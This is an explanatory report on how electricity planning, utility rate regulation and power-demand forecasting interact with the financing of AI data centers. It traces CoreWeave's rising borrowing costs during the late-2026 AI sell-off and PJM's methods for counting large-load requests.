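# Fast financial markets and slow power planning in the AI investment boom

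## How electricity is planned and paid for, and what data centers ask of it

Electricity planners decide years in advance which power plants and transmission lines to build and how customers will pay for them. In the United States, companies that build data centers for artificial intelligence (AI) have become a leading source of new demand. Klaus and MacCarthy (2025), in *Boom or bust*, a commentary for the Brookings Institution, wrote that a large plant or line takes eight to ten years to plan, permit and construct, while developers were asking for power within two to three. Investors can change their minds much faster. In April 2026 CoreWeave, a heavily indebted company that rents out AI computing power, sold bonds paying 9.75 percent, according to MarketWatch's *CoreWeave's AI bonds tumble, raising red flags for the wider market* (2026). In mid-October two days of selling pushed the yield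 on its bonds above 15 percent, as Phillips and Peck (2026) reported in *AI tremors felt in corporate bond market*.

A bond's yield is the return a buyer gets at the current price. CoreWeave still pays 9.75 percent on the April bonds, whatever price they trade at. The higher yield matters when the company next borrows, which it has to do often because it expands on borrowed money.

### Who does what

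A utility delivers electricity within a territory, usually as the only company permitted to do so. Its customers, known as ratepayers, cannot easily switch to another company, so a regulator decides what it may charge them. In the United States, that regulator is usually a state commission. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission oversees interstate transmission and wholesale sales, meaning sales between companies before the power reaches the final customer.

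Investors own the largest utilities, cities own others, and cooperatives belong to the people they serve. If a big customer fails to pay, a cooperative has no outside shareholders who could absorb part of the loss. The Northern Virginia Electric Cooperative, which owns no power plants and buys its electricity wholesale, expects data centers to account for more than 95 percent of its energy sales by 2032, according to the trade publication Utility Dive.

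A grid operator runs the transmission system across a region that often includes many utilities. It balances supply and demand from moment to moment, runs the wholesale market and plans new transmission. The largest in the United States, PJM Interconnection, covers all or part of 13 eastern states and the District of Columbia, but it owns no power plants or transmission lines.

A merchant generator owns power plants and sells their output at market prices. It has no captive customers. If it builds a plant and prices then fall, its shareholders and lenders take the loss, though a long-term contract can shift some of that risk to the buyer.

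How these parts fit together depends on the state. In Louisiana and much of the Southeast, one vertically integrated utility owns both the plants and the wires and serves every customer in its territory. When a data center applies for service there, the utility plans the plant, asks the state commission to approve it, and recovers its cost through regulated rates. In Ohio, Pennsylvania and most of Texas, utilities own the wires while merchant generators compete to supply the power. Nobody there can order a plant on behalf of all customers, so companies build when they expect prices to repay them. In PJM, part of that expected income comes from a capacity market, an auction that pays plants to be available in a future year.

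Some states mix the two. Dominion Energy in Virginia, which serves the densest cluster of data centers in the country, owns plants and wires and also belongs to PJM. A new data center in its territory can therefore affect costs through both Dominion's building program and PJM's regional market.

### Energy used and capacity held ready

Planners measure power, the rate at which electricity flows, in watts. A gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts, or a thousand megawatts. Klaus and MacCarthy equate it with the needs of 750,000 homes, or about 1.3 kilowatts per home. Meta's planned data center in Louisiana could draw up to 2.2 GW, and a proposed campus in Texas would need 11 GW, about as much as the Canadian province of Alberta uses at its peak. Earlier data centers were far smaller. The International Energy Agency (IEA, 2025), an intergovernmental research body, estimates that a typical site run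 by a large cloud company uses as much electricity as 100,000 households, and that the largest site under construction would use as much as 2 million.

Energy is power multiplied by time. A constant load of 1 GW uses 8,760 gigawatt-hours, or 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh), in a year. Most headlines report annual energy, but planners cannot determine from it how many plants to build. The 1.3 kilowatts per home is an average over the year, and a home may draw several times as much on a hot evening with the air conditioning running. The system needs enough plants for that evening, and many of them are partly idle for the rest of the year.

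This is why American coal plants and combined-cycle gas plants ran at only 50 to 55 percent of their potential over the past decade, a figure reported by Levitt and Giuffre of the data company S&P Global. In the tightest hours, however, spare capacity across the whole country comes to about 70 GW, slightly more than California's peak demand. They compare this with some 85 GW of data center requests expected by 2030. Because plants break down and need repairs, a grid needs a margin above expected demand, and serving 85 GW reliably takes about 100 GW of capacity. That puts the gap nearer 30 GW. This figure probably understates the shortage where developers want to build, since much of the spare capacity is far away and the lines between may not be able to carry the power.

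Data center developers talk in nameplate capacity, the most power the equipment could draw, while researchers often count the electricity actually consumed. Smith (2025), in *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, a presentation of work at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, warned that converting one into the other is tricky. Blanford, Wilson and colleagues at the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research body for the power industry, estimated in *Powering Intelligence* that American data centers had 35 to 44 GW of computing capacity in 2024 and used 177 to 192 TWh. Running at full capacity all year, that equipment would have used 307 to 385 TWh. Actual use was a little over half of that, even though it includes cooling and the capacity figure does not. The EPRI researchers therefore treat announced capacity as an indicator of projects in the pipeline, not as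 a forecast of peak demand.

### How a regulated utility earns its money

Most American regulators set a utility's prices by a method called cost-of-service regulation. The utility reports what it costs to serve its customers, the commission reviews the claim, and the result is a sum that the utility may collect in a year:

**allowed revenue = operating cost + depreciation + (rate base × allowed return)**

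Operating cost covers fuel, wages, maintenance, taxes and power bought from others. Depreciation repays the money invested in plants and lines, with a portion repaid each year over their expected lives. The rate base is the part of that investment customers have not yet repaid. The commission sets the allowed return, a percentage that covers interest for the utility's lenders and profit for its shareholders.

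Entergy, a utility based in Louisiana, announced that it would spend $3.2 billion on three gas plants, totaling 2.3 GW, to serve the Meta data center. Suppose that customers repay that sum in equal yearly parts over 30 years, and that half of it came from lenders at 5 percent and half from shareholders at 10 percent, for a blended return of 7.5 percent. (These are round numbers, not Entergy's actual terms.) In the first year customers would owe $107 million in depreciation and $240 million in return, of which $160 million would go to shareholders. The return shrinks each year as the rate base does. Over 30 years it adds up to about $3.7 billion, so customers would pay $6.9 billion for plants that cost $3.2 billion, not counting fuel or staff.

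If the utility instead buys the same power from a merchant generator, the payments enter the formula as operating cost. Customers reimburse them dollar for dollar, and shareholders usually earn nothing on them. The same goes for money spent on fuel or repairs. A utility that wants to raise its profit therefore has to enlarge its rate base by building. In 1962, the economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson showed that a company under this kind of regulation has reason to use more capital than it needs whenever its allowed return is higher than the return its investors require. If the commission set the two equal, the incentive would disappear. But nobody can directly observe the return investors require, and utilities and consumer advocates argue over it in most rate cases.

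A commission can limit this incentive by refusing to approve a plant or by keeping imprudent spending out of the rate base. Spending is prudent if the decision to spend was reasonable when the utility made it. Still, a request for several gigawatts gives a utility a justification for building and the prospect of higher earnings.

To set prices, the commission splits the allowed revenue among groups of customers and divides each group's share by the electricity and capacity it expects them to buy. The demand forecast is therefore used both to justify building the plant and to set the number of units over which its cost is spread. If the demand arrives, a large new customer can pay a good part of the system's cost. Otherwise, depreciation and return on the finished plant stay much the same but are spread over fewer units.

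Klaus and MacCarthy point out that gas plants typically operate for 30 years, whereas data centers sign contracts of 10 or 15 years. In the example above, customers would still owe $1.6 billion on the plants after 15 years. If the data center left then, that amount, less whatever the plants could earn elsewhere, would be a stranded cost.

### Who is asking for the power

Hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. They have funded most of their construction with profits from older businesses, and utilities regard them as safe customers. Neoclouds are younger companies that rent out AI computing and rely heavily on debt. CoreWeave, the best-known, owed about $50 billion by mid-October 2026, according to *CoreWeave shares, bonds headed for steep weekly losses*, a Reuters story carried by KSL.

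A developer often stands between these companies and the utility. It finds the land, secures the power connection and puts up the building, which it leases to a hyperscaler or neocloud. The developer borrows most of the money from banks or bond investors, who rely on the tenant's rent for repayment. In June 2026, the developer Applied Digital sold $1.59 billion of junk bonds (bonds rated below investment grade) at 7 percent to build a data center for CoreWeave, as Stan (2026) reported in *CoreWeave borrowing costs drop from 10% to 7% in six months*. CoreWeave itself depends on a few customers. Advait Arun of the Center for Public Enterprise, a nonprofit, calculated in late 2025 that Microsoft and the chip maker Nvidia supplied more than 70 percent of CoreWeave's revenue, and that CoreWeave owed over $56 billion in data center lease payments over roughly ten years.

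A utility may thus sign a contract with a developer that depends on rent from a neocloud, which in turn depends on income from a hyperscaler. A failure at any of these companies can affect the utility, even though it has dealt with only one of them. The financing can also be circular. Daniel Farris, a lawyer who works on data center and energy contracts, told Utility Dive that chip makers invest in neoclouds, which then spend the money on the investors' chips. This makes it harder for a utility to judge how much independent demand is behind a request for power.

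Hyperscalers use outside money too. Meta owns 20 percent of two data center projects in Louisiana and Texas and has promised to fund the same share of their combined expected cost of $41 billion, according to *Follow the CAPEX*, a quarterly tally of the companies' spending (Fitzgerald, 2026). That leaves about $33 billion for other investors to provide. Meta will lease the Texas site from 2028 and the Louisiana site from 2029.

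### The scale in 2026

By Fitzgerald's count, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier. They also raised their full-year spending plans between January and October.

| Company | 2026 spending plan, as of January | As of October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
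| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |

These totals are worldwide and include some spending on things other than AI. Amazon's cloud division accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion total in the third quarter. Much of the money also buys equipment that will not last nearly as long as a power plant. Google told investors that about 65 percent of its spending on technical infrastructure that quarter went to servers and networking equipment, which generally have useful lives of six years.

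Spending has begun to exceed the cash that pays for it. The four companies' combined free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment, fell to $62 billion in the twelve months to September from $209 billion a year earlier. In the third quarter it was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta. The IEA had warned in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, published in April 2026, that data center investment had grown too large for company balance sheets alone, so the pace of building and of growth in electricity use would be sensitive to market sentiment.

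By the same IEA analysis, the world's data centers used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, 17 percent more than the year before, and will use about 950 TWh in 2030, around 3 percent of world demand. In the United States, data centers already use roughly 4.5 percent of electricity, and researchers expect them to account for more than 40 percent of the growth in demand over the next five years (Marshall 2026, *US data centers' electricity use could double by 2030, DOE lab says*).

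Two projections of data centers' share of American electricity use in 2030 start from different evidence. EPRI projects 9 to 17 percent, based on data on sites in operation, under construction and announced. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2026) estimates 11.8 percent, with a range of 9.5 to 15.3, based on planned shipments of computing equipment. Both have the share at least doubling, but neither is precise enough to settle how much to build. EPRI's range runs from roughly 380 to 790 terawatt-hours, a gap more than twice as large as the total that all American data centers used in 2024. The uncertainty is also greatest where the load is concentrated. In Virginia, where data centers already use over 20 percent of the electricity, EPRI's range for 2030 is 39 to 57 percent.

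Most of the evidence on these questions comes from the United States, chiefly because so much of the building is there. American data centers used about 180 TWh in 2024, more than two-fifths of the world total, according to IEA figures. The four biggest spenders are also American, and American utilities that want to raise rates must file their costs and forecasts with state commissions, largely in public. The lessons will not apply equally well everywhere. European Union law generally separates the ownership or control of networks from that of power plants, so experience from Ohio or Pennsylvania is probably a better guide for the EU than experience from Louisiana.

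## How a fall in AI valuations reaches data center projects

When investors sell a company's shares and bonds, their prices fall and the company has to offer better terms to raise new capital. If it cannot afford those terms, it postpones a stock listing or a loan, and a data center that depended on the money stalls. A tenant waiting for the data center may have a right to cancel its lease, and a developer with neither a loan nor a tenant may eventually withdraw its request for power. The early steps can happen within days, but the later ones take months or years, and other sources of money can stop the process at several points.

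### The sell-off of October to December 2026

Investors began selling AI shares and bonds around the world on October 7, 2026, over worries about the economy and the scale of AI spending, Burns (2026) reported in *CoreWeave Debt Tumbles Anew as Korean Neocloud IPO Tanks*. A week later, the main index of semiconductor shares had fallen for six trading days in a row and was down 7.5 percent for the month, according to Phillips and Peck.

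The worst day was November 5, when the Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology companies, lost 5.5 percent and ended 11.9 percent below its October record, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months as data centre backlash*. The chip makers Nvidia and Advanced Micro Devices fell 9.3 percent and 17.3 percent, and CoreWeave fell 9.8 percent. GE Vernova, which makes gas turbines and other power equipment, fell 7.5 percent. Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft lost only 2 to 4 percent each.

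Stanciuc linked the selling to that week's midterm elections, in which voters had backed limits on data centers. The timing fits only loosely, because on November 4, the day after the vote, the Dow Jones Industrial Average rose 3 percent, its best performance after a midterm since 1982.

Chip shares lost a quarter of their value over October and November, according to *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026), by the financial news site 24/7 Wall St. The Nasdaq fell again on December 4, to 24,187, according to the news agency Xinhua. That was half a percent below its November 5 close, so the broader market had neither recovered nor fallen much further in a month.

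A fall in AI valuations does not affect a construction site if prices recover before its owner needs money, or if the owner has already raised enough for the next year or two. CoreWeave had not raised that much. *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company expects to spend $37 billion to $39 billion on capital projects in 2026, about three times its expected revenue of $13 billion to $13.3 billion.

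### What happened to CoreWeave's cost of capital

In June, CoreWeave issued bonds that yielded 9.675 percent. By mid-October they yielded about 15 percent, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026). These appear to be the six-year notes that Burns describes, which pay 9.625 percent interest on their face value. On October 20 the notes traded at 77.5 cents on the dollar. A buyer who paid $775 would receive $96.25 a year and, if CoreWeave survived, $1,000 in 2032. The interest and the $225 gain together give a yield of 15.7 percent.

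Investors can also buy insurance against a company's default, known as a credit default swap. Its price is quoted in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point, of the insured sum per year. Insurance on CoreWeave's debt cost nearly 1,100 basis points on October 15, according to EconoTimes, which cites Axios. Slashdot's *CoreWeave's Debt Stress Tests Private Credit's AI Financing Boom* (2026) includes a Reuters story that puts the price at about 1,200 that week. At that level, insuring $10 million of debt cost $1.2 million a year. Under the usual assumption that lenders recover 40 cents on the dollar after a default, those prices imply an 18 to 20 percent chance of default each year. The chance that investors actually expected was probably lower, because sellers of insurance also charge for bearing the risk.

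CoreWeave's shares fell 15.5 percent on October 14 alone. They lost 23.6 percent over the week, according to 정's (2026) summary of a Financial Times report, *美 AI 데이터센터 건설 차질 늘어⋯전력난·자금 부담 탓*. Reuters reported a loss of more than 25 percent over the five trading days to October 16, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yield Briefly Tops 16% as Earnings Week Begins* (2026). Over all of October, the shares lost more than 40 percent, the Austrian news agency APA reported in *CoreWeave übertrifft Umsatzprognosen deutlich* (2026).

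Reports also give different totals for CoreWeave's debt, mainly because they refer to different dates:

- **$35.6 billion** is the total indebtedness in its quarterly filing for June 30. The company could draw another $10 billion from loans it had already arranged.
- **$46.9 billion** is the debt on its balance sheet at the end of September. Over the summer it had sold $4.2 billion of convertible notes, which holders can exchange for shares, and closed a $2.6 billion loan.
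- **About $50 billion** is the figure Reuters took in mid-October from the data company LSEG. It may include newer loans, or loans that CoreWeave had signed but not fully drawn.

None of the three appears to include the data center leases that Advait Arun put at over $56 billion. CoreWeave paid $846 million in interest on the debt alone in the third quarter, about four times its operating income of $207 million.

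The fall in bond prices raised the interest rate CoreWeave would pay on new borrowing, but did not change the interest it owes on its existing bonds. At 15.7 percent, a new $1 billion bond would cost CoreWeave $157 million a year in interest, compared with $97 million at June's rate.

Lenders did not treat all of CoreWeave's debt alike, though. Burns reports that on October 22, when the unsecured notes were trading around 80 cents on the dollar or below, three large secured loans were still at roughly 98 to 99.5 cents. Unsecured lenders depend on the company as a whole, while secured lenders have a claim on particular assets and, in CoreWeave's case, often on a particular customer's payments. If that customer is a company such as Microsoft, the lender can worry much less about CoreWeave itself. The wider junk bond market also remained open. The average yield on junk bonds was 8.41 percent,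 an 18-month high but only a little over half of what CoreWeave's notes yielded, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave’s High-Yield Bond Yield Reaches 15% as Borrowing Costs Rise* (2026).

CoreWeave used this difference. On November 10, less than four weeks after the worst day for its shares, finance chief Nitin Agrawal said the company would issue no more unsecured debt at the parent company through 2027 at current yields, and would instead take out a loan secured on customer contracts. Early talks pointed to a rate of 7 to 7.5 percent, Dina reported. CoreWeave also expected about $9 billion in customer prepayments and deposits within three months, and set up a program to sell up to 35 million new shares. Its shares rose more than 7 percent in after-hours trading.

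This rescue depends on the customers. In the third quarter they advanced CoreWeave $2.1 billion, more than its operating cash flow (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow*). If customers no longer wanted more computing power, both the prepayments and the contracts that secure the loans would stop coming.

The remaining option is to sell shares. George Schultze, an investor in distressed companies, told Burns that CoreWeave might be forced to do so because bond buyers would tire of funding the expansion. After its share price falls 40 percent, however, a company has to issue two-thirds more shares to raise the same sum. But analysts at Goldman Sachs argued on October 19 that the market was overestimating CoreWeave's future borrowing costs. The bonds rose briefly, then hit new lows the next day.

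### Postponed listings

Companies that had not yet gone public had fewer choices. Firmus Technologies, an Australian neocloud backed by Nvidia, began marketing its stock listing on October 6 and shelved it within three days, citing a lack of investor appetite. SB Energy, an affiliate of the Japanese investor SoftBank, also postponed or suspended a listing, according to one summary. Elice Group, often called the South Korean CoreWeave, had set its offer price on October 6, before the sell-off, and went ahead with its listing. Investors had asked for almost 400 times as many shares as it offered, but the shares fell more than 32 percent on their first day of trading.

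A company can therefore postpone a listing much faster than a utility can plan a new substation. The postponement does not necessarily cancel the company's projects, because it may return to the market when prices recover, find a private investor, or borrow against a contract as CoreWeave did. Nebius, another neocloud, had raised $5.75 billion from convertible notes in August, so it already had cash when the sell-off began. The companies most at risk need a large sum soon and have no contract with a strong customer that they can pledge.

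James Martin, a credit strategist at the bank SMBC, told Reuters that lenders were still willing to finance projects further from completion but were demanding more compensation. A project that still needs two years of construction exposes the lender to delays, local opposition and another fall in the market, while a nearly finished one will soon earn rent.

### From an unfinanced building to a withdrawn request

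A rise in interest rates is hardest on a developer that has already agreed on the rent. In a hypothetical case, a developer borrows the full $1 billion cost of a data center, and the tenant has agreed to pay $120 million a year. At 7 percent, interest is $70 million a year, which leaves $50 million for upkeep and repayment. At 9 percent, only $30 million is left. Above 12 percent, the rent does not cover the interest, and no lender would expect to get its money back.

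In that position the developer can ask the tenant for a higher rent or an advance, put in more of its own money, or sell the project. These negotiations can take months. Meanwhile, the tenant's contract sets deadlines for financing or finishing the building, and the tenant may have a right to leave if the developer misses one.

A $45 billion contract between Nscale, a British neocloud, and the AI developer Anthropic shows how this might happen. By 정's account of the Financial Times report, Anthropic could end the contract if Nscale fails to raise the money for a data center in West Virginia or misses the deadline for handing it over. 정 does not report that Anthropic intends to leave. Nscale's plans for a stock listing suffered on October 19, when Microsoft cancelled a data center deal in the United Kingdom. Burns writes that the cancellation raised fears of power grid problems affecting contracts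 in the United States. If those fears were right, a power shortage was helping to cause the financing trouble, the reverse of the sequence described so far.

The reported end of another Microsoft contract is weaker evidence than it first appears. In early November, Bloomberg's *Microsoft Winding Down Oracle Deal to Rent AI Cloud Capacity* (2026) cited unnamed people who said that Microsoft had declined to renew its rental of computing capacity from Oracle, a large software and cloud company. Reuters' *Microsoft is winding down Oracle deal to rent AI cloud capacity* (2026) repeated the report without confirming it separately. Bloomberg's sources said Microsoft declined because the servers used older Nvidia chips that no longer met its specifications. Oracle replied that demand remained strong for older chips too, and had said in September that it was renewing contracts for four-year-old ones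 at a 20 percent premium.

Nothing in the Bloomberg account involves a data center closing. If Oracle rents the same machines to someone else, the site's electricity use may hardly change. (An earlier story, in June, that a large Microsoft deal with Oracle had collapsed was a separate matter. Oracle called it inaccurate, as Hale (2026) reported in *Oracle slams report claiming a massive Microsoft cloud deal collapsed as 'inaccurate'*.)

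A developer that loses its tenant has little reason to tell the utility quickly. Places in the queue for a power connection are scarce, so the developer may keep its place while looking for another tenant, or sell it along with the land. A new owner with better credit can then revive the project, and the grid may still need the power plant planned for it, perhaps a few years later. If nobody takes over the project, the request may stay on the utility's books until the next payment or contract deadline forces a decision. The utility could be among the last to learn that the project has failed, and could keep planning a plant to serve it until then.

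### Why hyperscalers and neoclouds react differently

A lower share price does not reduce the cash that hyperscalers earn from their other businesses. It makes executives' stock awards less valuable and may bring complaints from shareholders, but Amazon does not have to sell shares to finish a data center. A neocloud like CoreWeave needs outside money from lenders, shareholders or customers to finish one. CoreWeave's third-quarter spending exceeded its operating cash flow by $7.5 billion, about twice its revenue.

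The difference was narrower in late 2026 than a year or two before, because the hyperscalers' spending had outgrown their cash flow. J.P. Morgan Asset Management estimates that the whole buildout, including developers and chip factories, could cost about $5 trillion through 2030, with about $2 trillion coming from investment-grade lenders. Worland (2026) reports in *Clean Energy Has a Lot Riding on the AI Data Center Boom* that shares in Meta and other large technology companies fell in October when Meta released its third-quarter results and said it might need to raise more capital.

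Some of Meta's commitments are also easy to miss. EconoTimes reported, citing Meta's second-quarter filing, that the company's maximum possible loss on the Louisiana data center venture was $46.03 billion. That sum is the total of Meta's investment, its promised funding and lease payments, and a guarantee of up to about $28 billion on the later value of the buildings, rather than an amount of debt.

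A neocloud is more likely to be forced to stop building, but a hyperscaler's decision to slow down would affect the power system far more. The four largest companies planned to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026. CoreWeave planned to spend $37 billion to $39 billion, so a 5 percent cut by the four would remove about as much spending as CoreWeave's disappearance. A cut by Microsoft could also affect the CoreWeave sites that serve it. In October, however, the four raised their plans while AI shares were falling.

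When a utility evaluates a request for power, it is useful to know who will pay for the building and the electricity, and where that company gets its money. An index of technology shares doesn't show this. The yield on the tenant's own bonds gives a better indication, because it measures what the company would have to pay to borrow more money for construction.

### Share prices as a signal of power demand

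Shares in power companies moved with the AI sell-off even though no large customer had publicly dropped them. On November 17, shares in Constellation Energy, the largest owner of nuclear plants in the United States, fell more than 3.5 percent. Dow Jones' *Utilities Down on AI Demand Doubts* (2026) attributed the drop to traders waiting for more evidence of demand from large customers, with Nvidia's results and Anthropic's stock market debut due within days. Constellation is a merchant generator, so its profit depends on the market price of power. When plants are scarce, a small change in expected demand can change that price a lot, which in turn moves the shares.

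A share's price depends on more than demand. If profits grow steadily, a simple formula gives the value of a company:

**value = next year's profit ÷ (return investors require − growth rate of profit)**

Suppose a power generator expects to earn $100 million next year, with profit growing 4 percent a year. If investors require an 8 percent return, the company is worth $2.5 billion. If they then expect growth of only 3 percent, because fewer data centers will need its power, its value drops to $2 billion. Its value would also drop to $2 billion if expected growth stayed at 4 percent and investors required a 9 percent return. Someone who sees only the 20 percent fall in the share price cannot tell which change caused it.

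Both causes probably contributed to the selling in the autumn. Phillips and Peck could not pinpoint what set off the selling on October 14, but that morning's inflation figure was higher than expected and briefly pushed the yield on ten-year US government bonds above 5.30 percent. Interest rates do not explain the selling on November 5, when that yield fell from 4.90 to 4.84 percent. Investors that day either expected lower profits or were less willing to take risks.

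A sudden fall in share prices can be a poor predictor of electricity use, as an earlier episode shows. In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released a model that performed about as well as leading American ones, after reporting that it had trained an earlier version at very low cost. Investors concluded that AI might need fewer chips and less power. On January 27 Nvidia lost 17 percent of its value, nearly $600 billion. Constellation and GE Vernova each fell about 21 percent, and Vistra, another merchant generator, fell about 28 percent. These falls were much larger than GE Vernova's 7.5 percent fall on November 5, 2026.

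Nvidia had regained nearly all of the loss within four weeks, though a wider market slump over tariffs pulled it down again that spring. Shares in the power companies took longer to recover. GE Vernova was back above its earlier price in May, Vistra around the middle of the year and Constellation only in the second half. Within two weeks of the shock, before these share prices had recovered, Google and Amazon announced spending of about $75 billion and $100 billion for 2025, well above what either had spent the year before. The IEA estimates that electricity use by data centers worldwide grew 17 percent in 2025. A utility that had cut its forecast in proportion to the fall in Vistra's shares would have seriously underestimated demand.

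The DeepSeek scare is only one case, and it does not prove that investors will be wrong next time. That scare was about efficiency, and people can end up using more AI when it gets cheaper. In the autumn of 2026 investors were worried about financing, and a lack of financing can stop a project even when there is demand for its computing power. Lower valuations can help cause the fall in demand that investors fear, but mainly at companies that have to keep raising money.

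### How many projects stalled in 2026, and why

The most widely repeated count comes from RegLayer, a company that tracks regulation, and covers only large American data center projects. RegLayer estimated that by mid-October, developers had delayed or withdrawn at least 47 of these projects during the year, or failed to win approval for them. Christian (2026) wrote in *There Are Signs of Serious Trouble in the Data Center Industry* that all 47 had "fallen through", but some were only delayed. The Financial Times, which published the count, attributed the industry's problems to power shortages, permits and the cost of financing, but the published total is not broken down by cause. Oracle, for example, had warned its partners in a New Mexico project that the power might arrive late, but kept its planned opening date.

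Relae, another firm that tracks projects, counted 16 cancellations in the third quarter, up from seven a year earlier. It valued the planned investment at $64 billion, as McLaren (2026) reported in *Data center cancellations double*. Local governments stopped 11 of the projects, or about 70 percent, by formally refusing seven and blocking four with zoning bans. Developers withdrew the other five. Relae attributes all 16 cancellations to community opposition, but the withdrawals are harder to classify, because a developer facing hostile neighbors and an expensive loan may drop a project that it would have fought for when borrowing was cheaper.

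The third quarter ended on September 30, a week before the sell-off began, so the sell-off cannot have caused any of Relae's cancellations. Nearly all of the period RegLayer covered also came before the sell-off. High interest rates had been raising construction costs all year, so finance may still have played a part in some cases. Later counts will be needed to tell whether the October falls stopped projects.

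Other totals vary widely because they count different things. The consultancy STL Partners estimated that public opposition had delayed or cancelled roughly $77 billion of American investment, according to The News International's *Data centre backlash hits $42bn of Europe projects* (2026). TechRadar's *59% of American oppose AI data centers being built in their community* gave $130 billion in delays and cancellations for the first quarter of 2026 alone. EconoTimes' *Later U.S. Data Center Plans Face Greater Regulatory Risk After 2027* (2026) put cancellations in 2026 at $260 billion or more, counting those that local opposition "accompanied", which covers projects that might have failed anyway. Dollar totals also depend on the investment developers announced, and a few very large proposals can account for much of the sum.

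These counts capture projects that opponents stopped much more reliably than projects that ran out of money. A refused permit leaves a public record with a date and a reason. A developer that cannot get a loan can stop work without announcing it, and may not admit the reason if it hopes to sell the site. The share of failures due to finance is therefore unknown, and probably larger than in the published lists.

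The difference between a delay and a cancellation also matters for power planning, because a site that opens a year late still needs its power plant. In July, Patrizio (2026) reported that up to half of the data center capacity planned for the year might open late. Analysts at the research firm Bernstein were more pessimistic and considered only about 35 percent of all planned facilities feasible.

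The risk is greatest for the projects furthest from completion. EconoTimes reports that most projects due in 2027 are already progressing, while plans for 2028 and later are more exposed to new restrictions. Lenders are also setting tougher terms for projects further from completion. A gas plant or transmission line that a utility approves now will open at the end of the decade or later, so it will mostly serve the data centers whose permits and financing are least certain.

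## How requests for power become demand forecasts, and how far to trust them

When a data center project loses its financing, its request for power may stay with the utility for months. Whether that request leads anyone to build a power plant depends on how utilities and grid operators count it in their load forecasts, the estimates of future demand they use to justify building. They discount requests at several points, and the methods differ from one utility to the next.

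### One request, from inquiry to forecast

Suppose a developer wants 1,000 megawatts (MW) for a site in central Ohio. The local utility, AEP Ohio, requires any new data center of 25 MW or more to file a form and pay a non-refundable fee for a load study. In the study, engineers work out whether the existing lines can carry the extra power and what the utility would have to add. The developer cannot sign a contract until the study is finished.

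AEP Ohio then offers a service plan and a contract. An electric service agreement requires the customer to pay for a minimum share of its reserved capacity, whether or not it uses the power. A letter of agreement is a weaker commitment.

The 1,000 MW can enter AEP's forecast before the developer signs either one. AEP's *2025 Load Forecast Adjustments* (2025), a submission to the grid operator PJM, includes customers with signed agreements and, in Ohio, every developer that had paid for a study. For developers without a contract, AEP multiplied the requested capacity by 85 percent, the minimum share that AEP Ohio's new data center customers must pay for. The 1,000 MW would count as 850 MW.

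PJM keeps no queue of large customers and depends on utilities to report them, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Kicks Off Annual Process of Vetting Large Load Requests* (2026). It asks for their figures each July, reviews them in the autumn and publishes its forecast in January. According to Mooney's *Incorporating Data Center Loads in PJM Long-Term Load Forecast* (2026), PJM's staff called a project "firm" in the January 2026 forecast only if the customer had signed a service agreement or a construction commitment. They assumed that a data center would take at least 36 months to reach full demand, and that it would use 70 percent of its final capacity unless the utility could support a higher figure. Power Magazine reported that PJM scaled down the demand it counted from projects without contracts according to their chance of completion.

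If the Ohio developer has signed, PJM would count 700 MW, phased in evenly over three years (233 MW after the first year and 467 MW after the second). If it has paid only for the study and PJM gives the project a 40 percent chance, the long-term forecast would include 280 MW. Only firm projects affect PJM's capacity auctions.

AEP's 85 percent is what the customer must pay for, while PJM's 70 percent is what PJM expects it to use. A high minimum payment protects the utility's income but is weak evidence of how much electricity the site will use.

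A forecaster's method can also count the same demand twice. PJM estimates ordinary demand partly from past use, which already includes existing data centers. In Mooney's illustration, data center demand grows from nothing in 2021 to 100 MW in 2025 and should reach 550 MW in 2031. A trend line through the first five years reaches 240 MW by 2031. If PJM added 550 MW to that, it would forecast 790 MW and count 240 MW twice. PJM therefore removes data centers from the historical data, extends the trend for everything else, and then adds the full 550 MW.

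PJM has tightened the process again for the forecast due in January 2027. According to PJM (2026), utilities must now describe each project's owner, location, stage, permits, control of the site and financial responsibilities. They must also ask customers whether they have filed the same project elsewhere and give state regulators a chance to comment. Bobbio (2026), in *Third-Party Review Of Large Load Adjustments*, traces these changes to instructions from PJM's board, which also wanted outside reviewers. The consultancy Charles River Associates is preparing an independent forecast. According to Stover and Patria (2026), the consultants estimate unconstrained demand for data center capacity, account for constraints on building, and reconcile the result with a count of individual projects.

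Under Bobbio's timetable, utilities had until September 4, 2026 to submit their figures, a month before investors began selling AI shares. PJM can still adjust for the sell-off before January. If it doesn't, utilities' next regular chance to report projects lost because of the sell-off will be in the summer of 2027, for the forecast that PJM will publish in January 2028.

### Why developers ask several utilities at once

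A developer that needs one site can ask several utilities for power and build wherever it can get connected soonest. A simplified example shows why this pays. Suppose that having power on time is worth $50 million to the developer, and that each utility has a 30 percent chance of delivering it on time, independently of the others. One request is worth $15 million on average. A second helps only if the first fails, which happens 70 percent of the time, so it adds $10.5 million. The value of each further request falls by 30 percent:

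**value of the nth request = $50 million × 0.3 × 0.7ⁿ⁻¹**

If a request costs $100,000, the developer should file 15 with utilities for one data center, because the fifteenth still adds about $102,000 in value. At $5 million each, it would file only four, and at $12 million only one. A higher price therefore removes duplicates faster than it removes real projects, although it might also drive out a developer with a sound project and little cash.

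A former senior director at Google estimated that such behavior could produce five to ten times as many requests as data centers, RTO Insider reported. The same article criticized PJM for barely reducing the utilities' numbers in its 2025 forecast.

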